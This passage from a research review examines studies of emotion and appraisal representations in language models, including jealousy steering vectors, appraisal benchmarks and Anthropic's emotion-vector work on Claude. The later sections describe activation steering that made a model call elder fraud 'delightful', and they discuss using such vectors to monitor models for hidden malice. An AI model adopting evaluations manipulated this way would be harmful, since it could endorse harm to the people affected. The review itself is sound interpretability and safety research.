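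The vectors themselves could also overlap. If the jealousy vector were an exact weighted sum of the superiority and relevance vectors, the same sum would hold for every hidden state, so the regression would have an $R^2$ of 1 on any collection of texts, even recipes. That would be a finding about the model's geometry, and it is one meaning of "linear combination", but it would not show how the model combines the two judgements when it reads about a rival.

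In the additive formula, relevance has 60 per cent of the weight of superiority, but in the models' last layers it has about as much weight as superiority, or more. This suggests that the activations do not simply reproduce the reference scores. Shou and Guan connect this shift to the human pattern of trigger and amplifier. However, an additive model could also have weights that change with depth, so such weights are not evidence of a switch.

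A direct test would compare the models' own jealousy ratings in the four cases:

$$I = J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00},$$

where the first subscript stands for superiority and the second for relevance. $I$ is 0 if the effects add up and 3 for the reference scores. The steering experiment could provide a similar test if Shou and Guan reported the low-jealousy vignettes separately. With a switch and a resistor, adding relevance should raise the rating sharply when the rival is already superior and hardly at all when nobody is.

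The pooled results only partly match the predictions from the reference scores. Superiority was slightly better at lowering jealousy in the models, as expected, since removing it from a high-jealousy vignette should lower the score by 4, while removing relevance should lower it by 3. But relevance was slightly better at raising jealousy. If the three kinds of low-jealousy vignette are equally common, introducing relevance should raise the score by 1 on average and introducing superiority should raise it by 1.67. The discrepancy could arise from the mix of vignettes after filtering, or because steering adds a fixed amount even when the factor is already present.

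### What the human evidence supports

Shou and Guan cite average envy ratings of 1.0, 2.1 and 4.0 from a brain-imaging experiment, *When your gain is my pain and your pain is my gain* (2009). According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 19 volunteers in Japan read about a protagonist and three other students. One student was superior in areas that mattered to the protagonist, one was superior in an unimportant area, and one had mediocre ability. The first student was the same sex as the protagonist and the second was the opposite sex, so sex varied along with relevance.

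None of the three was mediocre in an area that mattered, which is the case that would distinguish the two accounts. The additive formula $1.0 + 1.1S + 1.9R$ fits the three averages exactly and predicts 2.9 for the missing case. If relevance matters only when superiority is present, the prediction is about 1.0.

A 1984 experiment by the psychologists Peter Salovey and Judith Rodin, which Shou and Guan also cite, provides better evidence for an interaction. Envy stayed near zero unless participants had received bad feedback and faced a similar opponent, and relevance interacted significantly with these two conditions. This supports the idea of a trigger and an amplifier in people, and gives reason to expect that a language model with a similar pattern would not combine the appraisals additively.

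### What the weekday placebo rules out

Adding a large vector to a hidden state might raise jealousy ratings whatever the vector represents. The placebo is good evidence against this, because the weekday vector was as long as the others but had little effect. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* compares switching off emotion-related components with switching off random ones. The weekday vector is a more demanding control than random components because it at least represents something that the text mentions.

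But the placebo differs from superiority and relevance in many ways besides having no bearing on jealousy. Epidemiologists use similar checks, called negative controls, to detect bias in studies of medicines. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain that a valid control must have no causal link to the outcome and must be subject to the same biases as the variable of interest. If the control is not subject to an important bias, a null result does not show that the variable of interest is free of that bias.

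Emotional tone is one such source. The superiority pairs contrast success with failure, and the relevance contexts contrast a cherished dream with indifference. Tuesday and Thursday do not differ in either way. If the two factor vectors partly encode emotional intensity, steering them could raise the jealousy rating for that reason, while the weekday placebo would still have no effect. The placebo also would not reveal any part of the jealousy vector that the projection left in the factor vectors.

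A better placebo would be emotionally charged but irrelevant to the rivalry. It could be an unpleasant event, such as whether the protagonist's train home breaks down, or somebody else's good fortune, such as whether a stranger's child recovers from an illness. If neither placebo's vector raised the jealousy rating, emotional tone would be a much less likely explanation.

The prompts may introduce another bias because they ask for the appraisal directly. The hidden state just before the answer therefore also contains information about whether the next word will be "High" or "Low", and a vector built from it could raise a later rating just by making "high" a more likely answer. The weekday vector controls for this only if its prompt ends in the same kind of answer. Near-perfect accuracy on these prompts shows only that a model can judge superiority when asked. The regression on new vignettes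 is better evidence that it does so while judging jealousy.

### Malicious envy as the top of the scale

The reference scores come from a rule that people might not agree with. Shou and Guan's scale has five levels: indifference (1), longing without hostility (2), feelings of inferiority (3), resentment of an unfair advantage (4) and actively wishing for the other person's downfall (5). The rule never assigns 3 or 4. It assigns 2 when the rival is superior in an unimportant domain and 5 when the domain is important.

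Many psychologists treat benign and malicious envy as distinct rather than as two points on one scale. *#Blessed*, a study of envy on Instagram, cites correlations between them of only −0.07 to 0.32. According to *How the Big Five personality traits related to aggression*, the two differ mainly in whether the envious person thinks the other person's advantage is deserved and how much control they believe they have.

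An experiment in *The Role of Subjective and Objective Social Status* found more benign envy and less malicious envy when the other person deserved their advantage. Benign envy averaged 3.20 when the advantage was deserved and 2.78 when it was not, while malicious envy averaged 1.69 and 2.39. In Shou and Guan's baseball vignette, Mike becomes the ace just after throwing a perfect curveball, which makes his promotion look deserved, but their rule still gives the vignette the maximum score for malice.

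Relevance does not seem to separate the two kinds of envy either, though it does separate envy from admiration. Shou and Guan cite research in which people recalled experiences of admiration and envy. The domain was personally relevant in 22.5 per cent of the recollections of admiration, 90.0 per cent of those of benign envy and 97.5 per cent of those of malicious envy. A model whose ratings correlate strongly with the reference scores agrees with Shou and Guan's rule, but people asked about the same vignettes might not agree with it.

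### Steering strength and realism

Shou and Guan multiplied each unit-length vector by 15 in Llama and Qwen and by 3,000 in Gemma, whose activations contain much larger numbers. They chose these strengths to make steering effective. They scaled the weekday vector the same way, so the scaling does not explain why that vector had so little effect. However, the different strengths make the size of the shifts hard to compare between model families.

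A single steering strength per family also cannot show whether jealousy rises gradually or jumps. Kuang, Ismail and colleagues vary the strength in many small steps in *Cognitive Behavior Modeling via Activation Steering* and can locate the points at which a model's behaviour flips.

A shift in a rating also reveals little about the side effects of steering. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering a model's writing between joy and anger. Three raters, who did not know which texts were which, agreed that the emotional tone had changed as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Shou and Guan compute an expected score from 1 to 5, and a model could keep producing plausible scores after steering had ruined its ability to write. Asking each steered model to also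 explain its rating in a few sentences would reveal such damage.

The vignettes are artificial too. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote them from materials in psychological studies, and people then checked them for errors. This gives Shou and Guan close control over the factors, but such regular texts may be easier for the models than ordinary accounts of rivalry, in which people often leave out what matters to them. Shou and Guan suggest testing on literary fiction.

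They also propose using the vectors to monitor AI systems for hidden malice, such as resentment of a user's success. Their experiments measured only how models rate jealousy in a vignette, not whether models act on it. *neuralFOMO* (2025) measures envy-like preferences in models' behaviour, starting with abstract comparisons and then adding competitors, workplace stakes and close relationships. Repeating those tests while steering superiority and relevance would show whether the two vectors influence how a model treats a rival.

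## Changing the appraisals in the text

Steering changes an appraisal inside the model without changing the account. An experimenter can instead rewrite the account, for example by having a colleague forget to file the application. The result shows whether the model responds to the change, but not where in the network it does so or how it computes the response. If a model infers the same emotion whoever forgot the application, there is little point in looking for an agency direction that it uses to tell guilt from anger.

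Rewriting the text also works on models whose activations outside researchers cannot record, such as Claude and GPT. Studies have used it to change relevance, congruence, control and certainty, for which the table of steered dimensions is mostly empty.

### Swapping one person's interpretation for another's

*CAREBench*, from May 2026, contains 1,000 accounts, about 95 words each, that people in Britain and the United States wrote about recent events. The writers explained how they saw the event by answering five questions, one each on relevance, certainty, congruence, control and accountability (its term for agency). They then rated 22 statements from 1 to 5 and reported their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read only the account and answered the same questions as if they were the writer.

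In one account, a friend's 96-year-old mother has died. Asked how the situation had helped or hurt them, the writer answered that it had not really done either. An observer answered that it hurt because someone they knew had died. The experiment gives a model the story with the writer's explanation, then the same story with an observer's, and compares the model's two ratings:

$$\Delta\hat{a} = f(s, r_{\text{observer}}) - f(s, r_{\text{writer}}), \qquad \Delta a = a_{\text{observer}} - a_{\text{writer}}.$$

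Here $s$ is the story, $r$ an explanation, $f$ the model's rating and $a$ the person's own rating. For each dimension, the experiment uses only cases where the two people's ratings fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. It then correlates the changes in the model's ratings with the changes in the human ratings, and does the same for emotions.

On most appraisals, differences in the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5-9B correlated moderately to strongly with the human differences. The correlations were weaker for Llama 3.1 8B and PsyLLM, a counselling model, and the answers of EmoLLaMa, a model trained on emotion tasks, hardly changed. The correlations were strongest for congruence when measuring emotion intensity, and for congruence and general relevance when measuring emotion labels. Every model was worse at reproducing changes in positive labels.

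These correlations are easier to achieve than they may appear. Ratings on opposite sides of 3 differ by at least two points, so a model can do well on the appraisals mainly by changing its ratings in the right direction. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall size of the changes. If people's ratings differ by −3, −2, 2 and 3 and the model's differ by a tenth as much, the correlation is still 1. The human "change" is the difference between two people's ratings, not one person's response to new information.

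It is also unclear how far the swap isolates one appraisal. The formula uses the symbol for the whole explanation, which covers all five dimensions, so the other four answers apparently change too. Answers to the congruence question describe how the event helped or hurt, so they are likely to use plainly positive or negative language, and a model that detected only sentiment would respond to that. Nearly all ratings for general relevance were high, so few pairs can have disagreed about it. *CAREBench* cautions that the test does not prove causal reasoning.

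### Predicting the emotion without following the appraisal

Llama and PsyLLM identified negative emotions from the stories alone better than the human observers did. Their F1 scores, averaged over stories, were 0.60 and 0.59, compared with 0.56 for the observers and 0.64 for Claude. But the two models' answers followed changes in the explanations much less closely than Claude's did, so a model can evidently name the right emotion without being very sensitive to the appraisals.

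The questions that guided the writers included how the situation had left them feeling, and many of their stories state the feeling directly. For example, a man whose basketball team lost wrote that he felt upset and frustrated. A model can get "frustrated" right by repeating the word from the story, regardless of what it infers about control or blame.

Positive emotions were harder, though how much harder depends on the scoring. Averaged over stories, all six models scored below the observers on positive labels (0.22 to 0.56, against 0.62). With scores pooled across all labels, Claude scored slightly higher than the observers (0.54 against 0.53).

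In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) found a similar weakness when they tested seven models on 1,000 scenes where one event pleases one person and upsets another, with no emotion words in the text. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 67.3 out of 100. It recognised only about a fifth of the cases of joy, and mostly answered "relief" when it missed joy or gratitude. The two annotators scored 93.0, but they were scored against labels they had agreed on together, which inflates their score. The results show that models have trouble separating positive emotions when the text gives only the situation, but the scenes differ in many ways at once, so the test can't identify which appraisal the models get wrong.

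### Stating who was responsible

*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) controls the wording much more tightly. In one of its three scenarios, John and Bill promise each other to split a $10,000 prize, then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If one steals and the other splits, the thief takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. The text can then include a sentence in which John thinks the outcome is fair or unfair, and another in which he holds himself, Bill or both of them mainly responsible. Either sentence can be left out, which gives three fairness conditions and four responsibility conditions. Combined with four outcomes, three scenarios and three phrasings, these make 432 texts.

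Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and o3-mini chose John's most likely emotion from six options. Their choices matched the theoretical prediction in 52.0 to 57.9 per cent of cases, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. These figures are hard to interpret because the published predictions allow two or three emotions for three of the four outcomes. If John splits and Bill steals, for example, anger, disappointment and regret all fit the prediction.

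The ratings of emotional intensity are more informative. They varied with the outcome and fairness, and Gemma rated John as very angry whenever the text called the outcome unfair, even if he had won. The sentence about responsibility made little difference. Yeo and Jaidka expected the most anger when Bill stole and John held him responsible, but the models' ratings did not show that pattern. The models had still understood the sentence, since they answered direct questions about responsibility in line with it. Similarly, a probe can detect an appraisal that the model does not use.

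However, Bill has just broken a promise and taken all the money, so readers can already tell whose fault it is. The only rating options were "not", "slightly" and "very" angry, so a model that had already answered "very" could not give a higher rating. No people rated these texts, so the extra sentence might not have changed human ratings either.

The models also did the task in reverse, inferring the outcome and John's appraisals from his emotion alone. All four linked emotions to goal conduciveness (whether the outcome met his goals), for instance by rating it higher for joy than for anger. Their inferences about accountability were unreliable. Llama's ratings of John's and Bill's responsibility did not differ significantly between emotions, and the other three models' ratings differed but often did not fit the emotion. Part of this may be due to the questionnaire, whose published options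 for John's own responsibility are "mainly", "slightly" and "very" responsible, so a model could not answer that he was not responsible at all.

### Appraisals in the models' answers

Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machines Think Emotionally?*, covered more dimensions but did not vary them one at a time. Their benchmark, CoRE, has 308 one-sentence scenarios, such as eating a favourite food or choking on a piece of food, for 15 emotions. They paired each scenario with one question for each of 16 appraisal dimensions and gave the resulting 4,928 prompts to seven models. In each prompt, they told the model to imagine being a person who can feel emotions, then to explain and rate the appraisal.

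Most of the patterns are familiar from research on people. In every model, the main axis of variation in the ratings was related to valence, and responsibility and control were prominent in later axes. Guilt was associated with self-responsibility, and the best predictor of anger was a sense of having been cheated, not unpleasantness. Models differed more in which appraisals best predicted a given emotion. The average agreement between two models' rankings was 0.28 for guilt, the highest of any emotion, and 0.02 for surprise, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

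Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask whether appraisals can explain the models' "internal representations" of emotions, but they measured only the models' answers, not their activations. Their principal component analysis therefore finds patterns in ratings rather than directions in a hidden state. The ratings also depend on the answer format. When another language model converted the written explanations into ratings, these agreed with the models' numerical ratings in only 52 to 69 per cent of cases. The models also had to name the emotion before giving the appraisal, so their ratings may simply follow from the emotion they named.

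### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

| Dimension | Response to wording | Evidence from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Goal congruence | Among the strongest in *CAREBench*; linked to emotions in all of Yeo and Jaidka's models | No separate result, but steering pleasantness changes the inferred emotion |
| Goal relevance | Strong for emotion labels in *CAREBench* | Only relevance to identity, for jealousy |
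| Agency | Little effect on emotions in Yeo and Jaidka | Steering other-agency shifts answers between anger and guilt |
| Fairness | Clear effect on anger in Yeo and Jaidka | Disabling related neurons impairs RoBERTa |
| Control | Mixed | Disabling related neurons impairs RoBERTa; no steering |
| Certainty | Explanations improve ratings in *CAREBench* | None |

Agency has some of the best steering results but the weakest response to wording. The studies may not conflict, because Tak and colleagues used a different model and texts where agency was part of the event. The mismatch could also arise if steering other-agency pushed the model towards anger directly, or if the other-agency vector partly represents unfairness, which had a clear effect in the game-show texts.

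Results for control depend on the task. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the outcome and a person's emotion to infer how much control the person felt. It agreed with human participants 87 per cent of the time, while they agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. A model can exceed the agreement between participants by reliably giving their most common answer. These scenarios were synthetic. In *CAREBench*, which uses real accounts, models performed worst on control, accountability and certainty.

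*Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (2023) followed stressful situations over time. As the situations went on, people saw both losses and other unpleasant events as less changeable. ChatGPT's changeability ratings fell only for losses, and GPT-4's fell only for the other events. Both models are now old, but the design would still be useful because it tests whether a model updates its estimate of control as a situation develops.

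*CAREBench* could supply the certainty ratings that crowd-enVENT lacks. It separately rates whether the writer understood what was happening, knew what would happen next and had expected the event, so researchers could train a certainty probe and check that it does not merely detect predictability. Giving the open models the writer's explanation about certainty generally improved their certainty ratings, which suggests that they can at least use it.

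### The missing joint experiment

None of these studies tests whether a change in wording affects the emotion through an appraisal vector. Shou and Guan came close with their jealousy vignettes, but when they removed a direction, they did not replace it with its value from a matching vignette.

A joint experiment would start from pairs such as "I forgot to file the application, and the project failed" and the same sentence with "my colleague". People would first rate both versions on every appraisal, since blaming a colleague may also make the failure seem less fair. Let $\mathbf{x}_I$ and $\mathbf{x}_C$ be the model's hidden states for the two versions at the same layer and token, and $\mathbf{z}$ the other-agency vector, cleaned of the other appraisals and scaled to length 1. The change in wording moves the hidden state along that vector by

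$$m = \mathbf{z}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}_C - \mathbf{x}_I).$$

If the vector tracks agency, $m$ should be clearly positive for these pairs and close to zero when the edit changes only the weekday. The experimenter then runs the colleague version again and undoes just this movement:

$$\mathbf{x}_C \leftarrow \mathbf{x}_C - m\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The text still blames the colleague, but the position along the other-agency vector is now that of the original version. With $D$ as the score for "anger" minus the score for "guilt", the share of the shift that this reverses is

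$$R = \frac{D_C - D_{\text{undone}}}{D_C - D_I}.$$

Suppose $D$ is −1 for the original, 2 for the colleague version and 0.5 after the correction. Then $R$ is 1.5/3, or 0.5. Copying the whole of $\mathbf{x}_I$ into the colleague run would show how much of the shift can be reversed at that point in the network. If it reversed 90 per cent, the single direction would account for a little over half of that reversal.

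The experimenter would have to repeat this at every layer, and at the story's tokens as well as the last token. If the correction comes before attention has carried the relevant information to the last token, attention can reintroduce the colleague's blame. A low $R$ could therefore mean that the correction came too early, that the model keeps the information in a second direction, or that it does not use the appraisal. A high $R$ would be convincing only if it persisted after removing the emotion vectors from $\mathbf{z}$.

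Conversely, adding $m\,\mathbf{z}$ to the original version would test whether the movement is enough to turn guilt into anger. Using $m$ would also settle how strongly to steer, since a real change in the text moves the model's activations by that amount.

The model has to respond to the wording, so Qwen 3.5-9B would be a better model to start with than Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen responded more strongly to changed explanations, and its activations are just as accessible. Llama's advantage is that Tak and colleagues, Yeo and Jaidka and *CAREBench* all studied it, but its responses were fairly weak.

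## Whose situation the representations concern

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that her bank has frozen her account and asks it to download her recent statements. The assistant tries, but the bank's website blocks access. Suppose also that researchers have an appraisal vector for controllability, and the model's hidden state now lies far towards its low end. There are at least three ways to interpret this.

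The activation may describe someone in the text, here the user, who cannot access her money (the person interpretation). It may instead describe the assistant character's place in the conversation (the role interpretation). The website has just turned the assistant away, so the text will probably continue with an apology or another attempt. Or the system itself may be pursuing a goal, such as completing the download, and the activation represents how the refusal affects that goal (the goal interpretation).

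The role and goal readings are hard to separate because a language model acts by writing the assistant's part. On the role reading, the model tracks the assistant's situation much as a novelist can track whether a character is stuck without being stuck herself. The goal reading requires an objective that guides the system's behaviour even where the text doesn't mention it, but it doesn't require feelings. A chess program evaluates an event against a goal in this sense when it lowers its estimate of a position after losing its queen.

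### What the appraisal probes support

The appraisal probes of Tak and colleagues are evidence only that the model represents the situation of the person who wrote the text. Tak and colleagues trained the probes to predict how writers had rated events in their own lives. The word "I" in the texts refers to the writer, and nothing in the training data describes the model's own circumstances. Researchers could apply the same probes to a conversation with an assistant, but a linear probe produces an estimate for any activation, so the estimate would be evidence about the assistant only if it also predicted something about the assistant.

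Even the interpretation that the representations concern a particular person's situation goes slightly beyond the data. Most of the texts give one person's view of one event, so a probe for self-agency could succeed by detecting that somebody was to blame, without detecting who. A good test would use the scenes from Bommana, Saim and Jiang, in which one event pleases one person and upsets another. A probe that ties appraisals to people should give different estimates depending on which person the question in the prompt is about.

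There is also some older evidence about the point of view from which models judge these people. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, had GPT-4 rate the 1,200 crowd-enVENT texts that five readers had also rated. On 20 of the 21 appraisals, GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the writer. The table gives some of their results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

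| Appraisal | Writer and average reader | Writer and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Own responsibility | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Others' responsibility | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Own control | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Goal relevance | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Acceptance of consequences | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 has learned the viewpoint of a typical observer. But averaging explains part of why GPT-4 agrees better with readers than with writers. Averaging five readers' ratings cancels out their individual quirks, whereas each writer gave only one rating, so any sensible set of ratings should agree better with the average. Comparing GPT-4 with one reader at a time would be fairer. In any case, GPT-4 predicted the writers' ratings nearly as well as the average reader did.

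In a second experiment, Tak and Gratch used 200 scenarios that psychologists wrote to evoke 20 different emotions. A classifier identified the intended emotion in 94.5 per cent of cases when given ten of GPT-4's appraisal ratings, compared with 45.8 per cent when given people's ratings. Some of the difference arises because repeated ratings from one model vary less than ratings from many people, but the result also suggests that GPT-4 gave each situation the standard appraisal for its intended emotion. The study did not examine GPT-4's activations.

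### Emotion vectors from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic provide the closest evidence on the role and goal readings in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They examined emotion vectors and did not probe or steer appraisal dimensions such as control, agency or goal relevance. A finding about a "terrified" vector may not hold for a vector that represents low control.

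They obtained the vectors by the method that Hollowell later used on Gemma. The model wrote short stories meant to convey a character's emotion without naming it, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, such as an employee who has to train their own replacement. Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories through the model and averaged its hidden states from the 50th token of each story onwards. If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

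$$\mathbf{w}_e = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{e'}.$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions along which the hidden states varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these directions probably reflect something other than emotion. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

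These vectors, like the appraisal probes, come from text about characters. Evidence for the role or goal reading must therefore come from observing when the vectors activate in conversations and what happens when researchers steer the model with them.

### Changing only the dose

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked that the vectors respond to the meaning of a situation, not just to emotional words. In one template, a user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and only the number changes. Just before the assistant's reply, the vectors' activations varied with the dose.

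A second version better shows whose situation the vectors describe. The user feels great, says the pain is gone after taking either 1,000 mg (safe) or 8,000 mg (life-threatening) of Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. In the early layers, the activations at the number showed no clear systematic difference between the doses. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, both in the user's message and just before the assistant's reply.

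The user is not terrified, so the vector cannot be tracking the emotion she expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues take it to reflect the model's assessment of the situation. This interpretation would still fit a broad version of the person reading, in which the model represents what the event means for the user, whatever she thinks of it. Observers often make such judgements, as when they see someone step backwards towards a cliff edge. The role reading fits too, because we would expect an assistant to respond to an overdose with alarm. To support the goal reading, we would need evidence that the overdose conflicts with something the system is trying to achieve, and changing the dose cannot provide that.

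The experiment would be worth repeating with appraisal vectors. The user and a well-informed observer disagree about goal congruence, because the user thinks the pills have helped, and about certainty, because the user doesn't suspect that anything is wrong. A probe trained on writers' own ratings should match the user's appraisal if it has learned how people judge their own lives, and the observer's if it has learned what events generally mean for people.

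### From the user's last word to the assistant's first

In most conversations, the user's emotion and a suitable reply have a similar tone, so an active vector could represent either. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. In another, a user complains that the assistant's last response was useless. They compared the vectors' activations at the punctuation mark ending the user's message with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

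Activations at the colon and at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11. The "loving" vector was much more active at the colon in every prompt. Activations at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average activations over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message.

These three correlations probably don't all come from the same measurements. If two quantities correlate at 0.11 and one of them correlates at 0.87 with a third, the other can correlate with that third at no more than about 0.59. The reported value is at this limit, which would require the activations in the reply to be an exact weighted sum of the other two. More likely, the calculations used different sets of emotion vectors. This doesn't affect the main finding, that activations at the colon predict the tone of the reply better than activations at the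 end of the user's message do.

The change at the colon is good evidence that the vectors do not describe the user throughout the conversation. It supports the role reading, since the vectors shift to the assistant's emotional tone just as the assistant begins to speak. But a caring tone is compatible with many appraisals. An assistant might reply gently to an angry user because it judges the complaint fair, because it judges the complaint unfair but understandable, or because its training rewarded gentle replies to everyone.

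Some examples from longer transcripts come closer to an appraisal. When a user asked the assistant to review an attached contract that wasn't there, the "surprised" vector was barely active during the user's message but became much more active where the assistant noted in its written reasoning that there was no file. The violated expectation concerned the assistant's own task, not an event in the user's life. However, Sofroniew and colleagues chose such cases from the transcripts in which a given vector was most active, so they illustrate what can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

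### Speakers, whoever they are

If the assistant had an emotional state of its own, one might expect the model to represent it differently from anyone else's. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a difference in written dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly assigned emotion. They computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns:

| | During the human's turns | During the assistant's turns |
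|---|---|---|
| **Human's emotion** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| **Assistant's emotion** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two kinds of present-speaker vector were very similar, as were the two kinds of other-speaker vector, but a present-speaker vector and an other-speaker vector for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal. The model thus appears to represent the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along different directions, but it uses the same two directions whether the current speaker is the human or the assistant. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with the names of two ordinary characters. The vectors from the original stories resembled the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker ones.

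Steering gave some support to this interpretation. The user's message was only "Hi, Claude.", and the researchers added different vectors while the model replied. With the present-speaker vector for fear, the model expressed fear and begged for help. With the other-speaker vector for fear, it told the user that they were safe. The other-speaker vector for anger produced an apology. Some vectors worked less well, such as the other-speaker vector for surprise, which produced a welcome to a luxury car dealership. The researchers selected six of the 12 emotions they had steered for closer analysis because their effects were clear.

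The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain part of the expected response. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. The closest to "the other speaker is afraid" was "valiant". A vector could therefore be active because somebody else is in trouble, because the assistant is about to help, or for both reasons. Claude wrote the dialogues, so some of these pairings may reflect which emotional exchanges it tends to write.

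These findings count against a simple version of the goal reading, in which the system has a set of emotion vectors that it uses only for its own situation. They don't rule out that version for appraisals, which nobody has tested in this way. An equivalent study would vary whether each of two speakers caused a problem and whether each could solve it. It would show whether the model represents the assistant's control along a direction that it never uses for a human speaker's.

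### Whether anything lasts

The story-based vectors tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current or next few words. A person, by contrast, is usually still affected in the afternoon by bad news from the morning, even while thinking about something else.

Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a more lasting representation but found no persistent state tied to the assistant or to any other character. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had in five kinds of dialogue, including some where the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something neutral. On dialogues held back from training, the classifier was right in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when the researchers searched a large collection of natural documents for passages that strongly activated the classifier's directions,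 they found weak activations and little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues.

This objection to the role and goal readings is weaker than it might seem, because a transformer can retain information without keeping it constantly active. At every token, the attention units store vectors that the model can retrieve at later tokens. If the model marked an event as alarming when it first read about it, it could retrieve and use that mark thousands of words later. Sofroniew and colleagues make this point, and one of their experiments shows that such retrieval happens for people in a text. They used sentences that described two people with different emotions and then referred back to each. When a word like "her" referred to a calm friend, the "calm" vector's activation was low in the early layers and higher in the later ones.

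Retrieval of this kind would be enough for a functional state that keeps influencing behaviour. It is harder to show that the model retrieves an evaluation. An assistant that becomes more cautious after a failed download may be retrieving only the fact that the download failed and working out again, at each step, what an assistant would do next. Researchers could test this by removing only the emotion or appraisal direction from the stored vectors at the words that report the failure. If the later caution disappeared, the model would have been relying on its earlier evaluation as well as on the fact.

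The same search produced vectors for what Sofroniew and colleagues call emotion deflection, in which the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't show. In one training dialogue, an employee who had lost a promotion privately felt desperate but discussed the news calmly with a colleague. The "anger deflection" vector became active in the assistant's turn when users insulted the assistant, but not when they reported injustices done to others. When the researchers steered characters along such vectors, the characters tended to deny the emotion or avoid the subject, which suggests that the vectors represent concealing or denying an emotion rather than the hidden emotion itself. The vectors also became active on some very friendly prompts, which the researchers could not explain. The response to insults fits the role reading well, since a calm reply to an insult is a familiar situation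 in human writing.

### Preferences between activities

The preference experiment is the best argument for the goal reading, because preferring one activity to another looks like evaluating it. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, ranging from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs, and compared its scores for the answers "A" and "B". They then used these choices to calculate an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and the fraud 583.

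They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the emotion vectors' activations on the words that described it. An activity's rating correlated positively with the activation of the "blissful" vector (0.71) and negatively with that of the "hostile" vector (−0.74). To test for a causal effect, they added each vector to the model's activations on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

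On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a lead of $D$ points should win a comparison with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

If two activities start with equal scores, the model should choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time after a gain of 212 points and about 15 per cent of the time after a loss of 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, those that correlated more with the original preferences also had larger effects when added (a correlation of 0.85). Steering worked well only in the middle layers, although the correlations were similar at other depths. This suggests that the model uses an activity's emotional value to choose at a particular stage of processing.

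It is less clear that the model was still choosing between the same activities. The researchers steered at a strength of 0.5, adding a vector half as long as the average hidden state. In a separate check, they asked the model to describe the fraud while steering it towards "blissful". At a strength of 0.3, it called the fraud delightful and heartwarming, so it still recognised the activity but had changed its attitude. At 0.5, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model no longer registering what it was choosing. Repeating the preference test at 0.3 would help to settle this.

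Even if the effect survives at lower steering strengths, it has two interpretations. On the goal reading, the model evaluates each activity, the emotion vectors carry part of that evaluation, and steering changes it. On the role reading, the model predicts which option the assistant would name. It has learned what helpful, honest assistants tend to like and, from stories, that characters choose what pleases them. Making an activity look blissful would then make the model more likely to predict that almost any character would choose it.

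Two results favour role-consistent prediction. The highest-rated activity, at 2885, was openly admitting uncertainty, which barely activated the "blissful" vector. Doing something "genuinely boring" activated it about six times as strongly but was rated only 1159. The model seems to have ranked these two more by what a good assistant should say than by how pleasant they are. The base model, which only continued text because Anthropic had not yet trained it to act as an assistant, had similar preferences, except for a weaker preference against unsafe and misaligned activities. Most of these preferences are therefore unlikely to depend on goals that the model acquired as an assistant.

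Sofroniew and colleagues respond to the suggestion that the model is "just" simulating a character. They argue that the model does its work by enacting the assistant, so whatever shapes the character also shapes what the system does. This argument is convincing about practical importance, because a simulated preference that determines which task an AI agent takes on has the same consequences as any other preference. But it doesn't settle whether the preference is part of the role or reflects goals that would persist without it.

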